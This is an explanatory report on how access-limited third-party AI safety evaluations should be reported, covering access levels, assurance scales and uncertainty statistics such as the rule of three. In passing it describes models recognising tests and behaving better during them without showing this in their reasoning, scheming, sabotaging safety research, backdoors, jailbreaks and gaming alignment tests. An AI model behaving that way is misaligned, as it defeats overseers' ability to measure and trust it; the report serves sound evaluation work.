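# Reporting AI safety evaluations done with limited access: capped grades, wider uncertainty and the alternatives

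## What an access-limited evaluation leaves unseen

A third-party safety evaluation is a test of an AI model by an organisation that did not build it. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model. AI companies cite the results as evidence that a model is safe enough to release, and governments and customers use them to decide how far to trust it.

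The evaluators include non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 (2025) that covered long unsupervised work, scheming, planning laboratory experiments and offensive cybersecurity. Tests of behaviour often use staged situations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models play a research assistant inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell the staged situation from real use, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

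How much an evaluator learns about a model depends heavily on what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model, and time. An evaluation is access-limited when a shortage of any of these restricts its conclusions.

### Access to the model

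The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs, but can't see what happens in between. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator see and modify everything, including the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves.

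*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against relying on black-box access. It argues that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour). Evaluators with black-box access also can't tell which part of a system produced a result. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a toxin, the model may have refused or a separate filter may have caught the answer. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

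With white-box access, evaluators can also use the model's internal signals to search for failures, examine how it represents a concept, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on data they choose, to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal. Casper and colleagues concluded that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had. Their paper is a review of methods, so it shows which methods black-box evaluators can't use, but not how often those evaluators miss things.

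In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. Roborhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) reports that the translations showed suspicion of a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, but in under 1% of sessions with real users. None of that suspicion appeared in the chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, so an evaluator who read everything the models wrote would have found no sign of it. The percentages depend on the accuracy of the tool's translations.

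Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, go further and compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope. They describe it as mostly asking a machine whether it is safe, which undersells the better black-box tests, since these observe what a model does with a task rather than relying on what it says about itself. Their stronger argument is that a model may behave differently from one application to the next and black-box testing cannot cover them all, whereas inspecting the model's internals may reveal a harmful capability regardless of where the model is used.

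"Black-box" also covers a wide range of conditions. At its most restrictive, the evaluator uses the same product as the public, with safety filters that mask what the model can do and usage limits that keep the number of tests small. At its least restrictive, the developer supplies a version without refusal training, switches off the filters and shows the raw chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), external cybersecurity evaluators work with models whose safeguards the company has reduced, so that they can measure capability accurately. Definitions of grey-box access also differ. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access or a close equivalent, so a reader cannot tell from the term alone whether the evaluator could retrain the model.

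### Information and time

Evaluators need some information that is not in the model itself. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" access to mean access to documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. Without the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, an evaluator may not know whether a model that fails to answer a dangerous question lacks the knowledge or is following an instruction to withhold it. An evaluator who knows nothing about the training data cannot rule out that the model was trained on the test questions. And if the developer doesn't share its own results, outsiders cannot tell whether theirs disagree with them. Charnock and colleagues mention one partial remedy, in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. This is better than no information,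 but the evaluator still has to take the company's word for it.

Some risks depend more on the company than on the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives as examples whether a company's monitoring covers every place where it runs its models, and how staff respond to a worrying result. An evaluator who can only query the model cannot find out either.

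Time limits mostly hurt elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or further training. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with one to three weeks can run existing tests and find the obvious weaknesses, but usually has no time to design a new test, build the software that lets a model use tools over many steps, or repeat a run that broke. METR had this problem with OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and expected that more elicitation effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

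Besides causing delay, a long testing window gives the developer time to change the model, so the version tested may differ from the one released. The timing of the window also matters. Outside testers have often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such testing could not have caught incidents like the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

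### Which way the error leans

A false negative is a dangerous capability or behaviour that exists but that the evaluation did not find. Limited access makes false negatives more likely, and for capabilities there is a simple reason why. Let *C* be the best performance anyone could draw out of the model on some dangerous task, and *E* the best performance the evaluator actually obtained. Leaving aside chance and faulty tests,

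*E* ≤ *C*.

More time, better tools or deeper access can raise *E* towards *C*, but not above it. If a model breaks into a test network, the evaluator has shown that it can do so, whereas a failure shows only that those attempts failed. Because a higher score indicates greater risk, the shortfall between *E* and *C* makes the model look safer than it is.

Limited access probably also makes a model's behaviour look safer than it is, though the reason is less clear-cut. A model that deceives its users only in rare circumstances will look honest to an evaluator who never creates those circumstances. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will also look honest in those tests.

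An access-limited evaluation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra time and context can remove false positives, cases where the evaluator overestimated a dangerous capability. Faulty scoring software may credit the model with a success it did not have, and an evaluator with only a few days left may never rerun the test and discover the error. A model that saw the questions and answers in training may score well on a skill it lacks. Readers can also overstate the danger themselves if they apply results from a version with its safeguards removed to the public product. Limited access still tends to make models look safer than they are, but the strength of this tendency differs from test to test. It is strongest where the evaluator looked for a capability, found nothing and had little chance to try harder. Errors due to the number of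 tests run, by contrast, can either overstate or understate the danger.

### Access in late 2026

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, says that until this autumn third-party evaluations had mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. Some evaluators had deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

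Then Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published in September, acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, aiming to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace.

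OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of neural networks). The terms are narrower than the word "embedded" suggests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal evaluations, and says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses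 only internally.

Critics compared the programme with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the pre-approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme fell short of Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, since its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

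These arrangements cover two companies and a few questions at each. Much outside testing is still done through an interface, and some reviews involve no testing at all. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's document and called the result "relatively lightweight". All three are METR staff, and their review appeared in October, while colleagues were working inside Anthropic. A reader told only that METR reviewed Anthropic would not know which kind of review it was.

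### The finding and the knowledge behind it

A single grade can combine how safe a model appears with how much the evaluator was in a position to know. Suppose two models both receive a B. One evaluator had full access for two months and found moderate faults. The other had only a public interface for five days, found nothing wrong, and marked the model down because the evidence was thin. The first model's buyer should ask about the faults and the second's should ask for a better test, but neither buyer can tell this from the grade.

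In its reviews of Anthropic, METR judged the company's evidence separately from the risk itself. In May, METR (2026) said it did not think Anthropic's report on the risks from automated AI research "adequately supports its conclusion", partly because a staff survey behind it had problems with sample size and framing. This was a judgement on the evidence, and the risk could still have been low. In November, after spending time inside the company, METR could assess the risk itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

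Embedding an evaluator in a company also leaves readers unable to check some of what the evaluator knows. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August to October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Apollo Research faces a similar limit at OpenAI. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests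 to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo has also committed to listing the questions it could not assess.

Evaluators and rating bodies can express such limits in several ways. A grade cap sets the highest grade a subject can receive on a given kind of evidence, whatever its test results. With a wider uncertainty range, the evaluator keeps the same estimate but widens the interval around it to allow for what was not tested. A not-assessed entry is a field in the report that names a question the evaluator did not examine and gives the reason. An access label is a short code or phrase for what the evaluator could see and for how long. It may appear beside an assurance level, which indicates how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

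## Recording the access and putting a label on it

A reader needs the access record to check an access label. The record is a fuller account of what the evaluator could query, read and finish. In September 2026, more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling on evaluators to be transparent about "the nature of their access" and the terms of the evaluation. The letter does not specify the details, but the most important entries in the record are those a reader would otherwise have to guess.

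### What the record should contain

The record should name the exact version of the model and give the dates of testing. If the evaluator had several checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), each needs its own line. Since the developer may change the model before release, the evaluator should also record whether they confirmed that the tested version matches the released one or relied on the developer's assurance.

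When refusal training and filters are in place, the evaluator is testing a product rather than the underlying model. A failure on a dangerous task is much better evidence that the model can't do it if both have been removed. "Safeguards off" is too vague an entry, since a developer may switch off the filters and still supply a model that has learned to refuse.

The entry on the model's reasoning should specify whether the evaluator saw the raw chain of thought, a summary of it or nothing. Charnock and colleagues note that the chain of thought helps evaluators distinguish refusal or underperformance from a real limit on ability. A summary is weaker evidence because it may leave out the sentence that showed the model was refusing.

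A rate limit, the cap on queries in a given period, is most useful to a reader when the report also says how it affected the evaluation. An evaluator who planned fifty attempts at each task but managed eight should give both numbers.

Recording both working days and the number of staff would give a fair idea of how much testing was done. For its risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR gave an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March 2026. These dates don't show how much work each company received. Four calendar weeks contain only 20 business days, and five people can try far more in that time than one.

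A list of documents should identify versions as well as titles. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, records that the evaluators saw a version of the report with five passages that are not in the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen of their questions. The evaluators also tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed a conclusion, so that readers would know which conclusions they could not reproduce from the public version.

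The record should also state what rights the developer had over publication and whether it used them, even though these rights don't affect what the evaluator saw. If a developer can veto reports, only the ones it allows are published, and a reader of several favourable reports can't know how many unfavourable ones were blocked. A right to redact gives the developer less control than a veto, and a right to correct factual errors gives it even less.

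### METR's "scope and access" statement

METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August risk report opens with a statement headed "Scope and access". In it, Jurkovic and colleagues name the company's report as their only source and call the review "relatively lightweight". They explain that their engagement predated Anthropic's announcement of deeper access for evaluators, that they did not have that access, and that they expect different terms for future work. A second statement covers publication. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after comments from the company but kept its conclusions.

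The most useful part is the admission, placed before any finding, of what the reviewers lacked. Anthropic had announced the deeper access only five days earlier, so many readers would otherwise have assumed that the review drew on it. Sixteen days later METR published a review of another section of the same risk report, this time as part of a "high-access assessment" for which Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data.

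The October statement could be more precise, since it doesn't give the number of working days and "relatively lightweight" might mean anything from an afternoon to two weeks. Because METR reviewed a document, most of the entries about the model would be blank, but stating "no model access" would help readers who associate METR with testing. The veto is more serious. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want evaluators to keep full editorial control, and a company's power to block publication is hard to reconcile with that, even if the company never uses it. METR disclosed the veto, so readers can apply that standard themselves.

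### AL1 to AL3: what the evaluator was given

Two proposals from January 2026 would add standard levels to free-text statements like METR's. Their names are confusingly similar, and they measure different things.

Charnock and colleagues start from the European Union's code of practice, whose signatories undertake to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". Best practice means the techniques that model providers generally accept as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The state of the art is more advanced, at the forefront of research, governance and technology, and the more innovative processes go further still. A company can't tell from these definitions whether it must share a system prompt. The three access levels are meant to supply this detail,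 and each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, a version without refusal training, the chain of thought, and the option to switch filters off | System prompt and tools; outline of the training data; the developer's assertions about its own tests; how the safety filters work and perform | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
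| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, output probabilities, filter responses | Non-public tool configurations and settings; detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box: all internal activity, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective, direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

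The last column is the researchers' own interpretation of the code. The code explicitly supports some of it, such as the 20 business days, but other parts are inferred. For example, the code requires signatories to give evaluators who monitor a model after release the versions with the fewest safety measures, along with their chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators probably need the same before release, because the security risks and costs are likely similar. They place AL2 at the state of the art because companies have already provided its main components at some point. OpenAI, for example, has offered fine-tuning on custom data and shown output probabilities. When they wrote, outside evaluators had not tried AL3's white-box methods on a closed model.

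They also caution that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply with the code. An "AL1" label on a report therefore describes the access the evaluator received, but does not certify that the developer met its obligations.

The scheme's lowest level, AL1, requires too much access to cover the evaluations that most need a label. A one-week test through an interface, for example, is too short to qualify. Charnock and colleagues' description of AL1 is also hard to reconcile with its definition. They say evaluators at this level have too little time to rerun tests or design their own, but elsewhere they say a 20-day window makes this possible.

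A single access level also hides differences between dimensions of access. According to Charnock and colleagues, a company need not offer the same level on every dimension, and more access on one doesn't make up for less on another. For example, an evaluator who knows everything about the training data will still struggle to find a backdoor through a black-box interface. Suppose an evaluator could fine-tune the model, as at AL2, but received only AL1's information and had five days. The report would omit the fine-tuning if it gave only the lowest applicable level, or the short deadline if it gave only the highest. The description "grey-box with fine-tuning, minimal information, five business days" is longer than a code, but it avoids that choice, and readers don't have to look anything up.

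### AAL-1 to AAL-4: how much confidence the work earned

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for audits that cover a company's practices as well as its models. The levels describe how far an outsider can rely on the auditor's conclusion, which depends largely on how much the auditor had to take on trust from the company.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
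|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Queries through an interface; organisation chart; company statements about training; interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems or training runs; intentional concealment |
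| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to several key systems; chains of thought; samples of logs; option to remove safeguards; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
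| AAL-3, high | Ongoing, over several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of training data, weights and hardware; short-notice visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs, as far as the verification tools reach | Completely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware supply chains; unknown flaws in cryptographic tools |

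In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice. They expected AAL-2 to become achievable in early to mid-2026, and thought the two highest levels might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Reaching a higher level takes more than time inside a company. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI would be long enough for AAL-2, but auditors at that level must also confirm that the systems they examine are the ones in use, and check most of the company's safety case (its structured argument that a system is safe enough).

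In the sample conclusion for AAL-1, auditors report that within a three-week evaluation using API access (queries sent through a software interface), they found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The duration and access come before the finding, so anyone who quotes the full sentence includes them. But a reader can't tell whether the safeguards were on or how many attempts the auditors made, and "no evidence" would be equally true after ten attempts with poor tools or a thousand with good ones. Experiments would be needed to learn how ordinary readers understand the phrase.

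AL1 to AL3 describe what the evaluator was given. Someone who never saw the results could assign the level from the contract and the access logs, and the developer and evaluator could both check it. An assurance level is a judgement about what the evaluation achieved, much as medical reviewers rate their certainty in a finding separately from the finding itself. Brundage and colleagues write that at AAL-3 the conclusion is "highly likely to be true". A list of permissions can't establish that, because an evaluator who had white-box access and comprehensive information for 25 business days would have had AL3 access even if they ran a badly designed test.

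The level numbers on the two scales don't match either. Those 25 days are five working weeks, which is typical of an AAL-1 audit and shorter than the months AAL-2 requires. A reader who confused AL3 with AAL-3 would badly overrate the evaluation.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because Brundage and colleagues also specify a duration, access and methods for each level. An auditor who meets these specifications should not claim the level's intended confidence on that basis alone. Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation are on the list of things AAL-1 cannot detect, but not on the list for AAL-2. Months of grey-box work should help to find them, but the main technical methods at AAL-2 are reproducing a sample of the company's own tests and targeted red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Neither guarantees that the auditor elicited the model's full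 capabilities. The higher levels mainly protect readers against a dishonest company and do less about capabilities that are simply hard to measure, so an auditor who assigns a higher level should report the quality of the elicitation separately.

### AEF-1: a minimum instead of a scale

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party AI evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock and colleagues report that it also recommends giving evaluators, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, the developer's existing test results and known vulnerabilities. If users can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to as well. In its September letter, the Forum links to work by Transluce, METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as early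 adoption of the standard, and acknowledges that far more work is necessary.

What counts as "sufficient" access depends on the question. An evaluator checking whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice may need only an interface, while one looking for backdoors would want the weights. Both could satisfy AEF-1. A reader who sees "conducted under AEF-1" can infer that the evaluator considered the access adequate, but still has to check the record to find out what access the evaluator had.

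AEF-1 also has rules on independence, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that they are full of loopholes. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. The objection most relevant to labels is that an evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to please the developer now, which Bak-Coleman argues AEF-1 cannot address. This might also tempt an evaluator to describe thin access generously, which is harder to do when reporting the number of days or listing the documents than when using a word like "sufficient".

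### How buyers read the Common Criteria levels

Computer security has long used numbered assurance levels. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying IT products, a licensed laboratory checks a product against a "security target", which describes the protections the product offers and the threats and operating environment it assumes. The vendor writes the security target, often following a "protection profile", a ready-made set of requirements for a type of product. A separate Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) shows how deeply the laboratory checked the product. At EAL1, the laboratory tests the product's functions. At EAL4, it also studies detailed design documents, the vendor's development process and part of the source code. EAL7 requires a formally verified design.

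Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. Microsoft publicised the result, and people outside the field took the number as a grade for the system's security. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, wrote *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003) after many people asked him what the certificate meant.

Shapiro pointed out that Microsoft's rating was based on the Controlled Access Protection Profile, a set of requirements that assumes a well-managed community of non-hostile users. The profile covers accidental or casual attempts to break in and expressly excludes determined, well-funded attackers. Shapiro argued that a customer who took those assumptions seriously would not connect the computer to the internet. He also objected that EAL4 required a lot of paperwork about how the vendor developed the software but did not measure the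 software's quality. He concluded that customers could be fairly confident that Windows 2000 met its requirements, but that the requirements were inadequate.

In August 2003, less than a year after the certificate was issued, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The worm showed how little information the certificate gave ordinary customers, whose computers were on the internet. The certificate was still accurate, because the profile did not cover hostile attackers.

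The US scheme, which the National Security Agency oversees, began to move away from the levels around 2009. Two products with the same EAL might have met quite different requirements, and laboratories could interpret the general instructions differently, so results were hard to compare or repeat. Evaluations were also slow and expensive, and a higher level often meant more documentation without a clear gain in security. US officials switched to profiles for particular types of product, each with its own specified tests. A product must now conform exactly to a profile, and the US list of certified products shows which one. In 2014 the countries that recognise one another's certificates lowered the general limit for recognition from EAL4 to EAL2, except for products that meet a jointly written profile.

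Labels from both AI schemes can be misread in the same way. "AAL-3" sounds like praise for a model, but an AAL-3 audit could find that the model is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues list the blind spots of each level, which is better than giving a bare number, but the exclusions for Windows 2000 were also written down, and few customers opened the document that contained them. A label for an AI evaluation should therefore always appear with the claim it applies to and the main assumption behind it, as in "limited assurance that the model cannot carry out novel cyberattacks, assuming the company described its training accurately".

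The American remedy would be hard to copy because it depends on experts agreeing which tests a firewall or a phone should pass, and they have no such agreement for some of the gravest AI risks. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the science of loss-of-control risk, the risk that AI systems escape human control, as nascent at best. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine its overseers. Good scores on existing alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to game them. An official profile for this risk would standardise tests whose meaning researchers still dispute.

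### Access and evidence

Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* in September 2026, after key AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, and asked how to make the results useful. The distinction in the title matters for access labels because a developer can grant access that the evaluator has no chance to use. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information loses much of its value in a short evaluation, because the evaluators are unlikely to get through it. A label that lists everything the developer handed over would overstate what the conclusions rest on, so the record should separate the material the evaluator received from what they examined.

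Even when evaluators use the access they have, they may not be able to settle the question. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study of research acceleration had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it. The label "high-access" was accurate for that study, but a reader who took it to mean "high-confidence" would have been wrong, and the redactions would have prevented them from discovering the mistake by examining the evidence.

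Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify and then reports on publicly. A reader could then judge whether the evaluator's access suited the claim. But companies do not generally make structured claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, as Cotra wrote five days before Apollo Research published its principles. Apollo Research hopes that developers will adopt its design. Until they do, evaluators may have to write the claims themselves.

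The Brookings warning applies mostly to labels that indicate deep access. A label that indicates shallow access can be enough to rule out a conclusion. For example, an evaluator who had only black-box access cannot support the claim that a model contains no backdoors, however many tests came back clean. White-box access removes that obstacle, but the reader still has to look at the tests.

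## Working out an uncertainty range

Readers can learn from an access label what kind of error to expect, but they need an uncertainty range to see how large it might be. A sampling interval accounts only for the limited number of tests the evaluator ran. Bounds for the untested part also account for what the evaluator didn't test, and their width depends on assumptions, not on sample size.

### Sampling error

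Suppose an evaluator sends a model 300 dangerous requests and the model complies with three of them. The observed failure rate is 1%, but another 300 requests of the same kind might have produced no failures, or six. The textbook 95% interval is

*f* ± 1.96 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*),

where *f* is the observed failure rate and *n* the number of tests. Here it runs from −0.1% to 2.1%, although a failure rate can't be negative. If the model had complied with none of the requests, the interval would have had zero width, as though 300 tests had proved that the model never complies.

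Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked the textbook interval on simulated test results for which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller question sets did worse. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would make the observed result reasonably likely. The limits of the Wilson interval are

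[ *f* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three failures in 300 tests give a range of 0.3% to 2.9%, and no failures give 0% to 1.3%. The choice of formula matters more in small samples. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a model correctly identifies 88% of 30 cases. The textbook interval is 76.3% to 99.6%, and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%.

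When no test fails, a simpler calculation gives an upper limit. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians call this the rule of three. With 0 failures in 300 independent tests, the 95% upper limit is about 1%. This limit is a little lower than the Wilson limit because the rule of three puts the whole 5% allowance for error at the upper end, while the Wilson interval splits it between the two ends.

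Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in a series of operations. They credited the formula to Hanley and advised using it when there are more than 30 cases. Their point also applies to a model that passed every test, because a run of successes puts an upper limit on the failure rate but does not show that it is zero.

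The limit is most useful for failures that are fairly common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model refuses them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. But if the question is whether the model fails once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000, refusing all 520 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.77, which would hardly change anyone's mind. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve the odds between that rate and one half as large. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, evaluators should stop asking for bigger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

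Better attacks are one way to get more evidence from each test. In another of Kaur's examples, with made-up numbers, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure of that campaign is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts in the one-in-1,000 case. An evaluator with a week left may therefore learn more by asking for a version without refusal training than by sending thousands more prompts through the public interface. However, the campaign has to succeed more often against unsafe models than safe ones. If it broke into 90% of both, a failed attempt would not be evidence of safety.

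*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several upper limits can also exaggerate the uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 tests without a failure in each of ten categories of harm, and users' requests divide equally among the categories. Averaging the ten upper limits gives 1%. Pooling all 3,000 tests gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the average failure rate. The pooled limit is lower because, if all ten rates were at their upper limits, the tests would very probably have produced at least one failure. The upper limit for any single category is still 1%.

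### Related prompts

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Evaluators often break this assumption by testing several wordings of the same scenario. For example, thirty scenarios with ten wordings each make 300 prompts, but if the model treats all wordings of a scenario alike, the evaluator has only thirty independent results and the upper limit is about 10%.

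Most cases fall in between. A common approximation divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten wordings of each scenario and a correlation of 0.5, 300 prompts count as about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit is 5.5%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, used Anthropic's models to measure how much grouped questions increase the standard error (the usual measure of sampling error) in real test sets. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. For RACE-H, another reading test,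 the standard error rose by only 10%. Evaluators therefore can't apply the same correction to every test, and Miller suggests publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions.

Miller's correction does not help when every test passes, which is when people most want to use the rule of three. It is calculated from differences between the observed scores, so when all the scores are the same, the corrected error is zero too. An evaluator with this result has to take the correlation from tests of other models, or assume a value and publish it. Bowyer and colleagues also found the correction unreliable for small test sets.

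Running the same prompt several times shows whether the model responds to it consistently. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each prompt twenty times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, changing the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary). A single run matched the majority of the twenty for only 92.5% of prompts, and three runs raised the figure to 95%. Repeated runs don't add new prompts, however, so an evaluator who ran 100 prompts three times each should not enter 300 in the rule of three.

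### Hours spent attacking

Expert testers who look for a way past a model's safeguards usually measure their effort in hours instead of prompts. If they succeed at a constant average rate of *r* times per hour, the chance of no successes in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). This drops to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so if they find nothing in *T* hours, the 95% upper limit on *r* is about 3/*T*.

For example, if five people each work 40 hours and find no break-ins, the upper limit on the discovery rate is 0.015 per hour over those 200 hours, or one every 67 hours. That is not very reassuring for a widely used model, because outsiders of similar skill who spent 10,000 hours attacking it could find as many as 150 break-ins at that rate.

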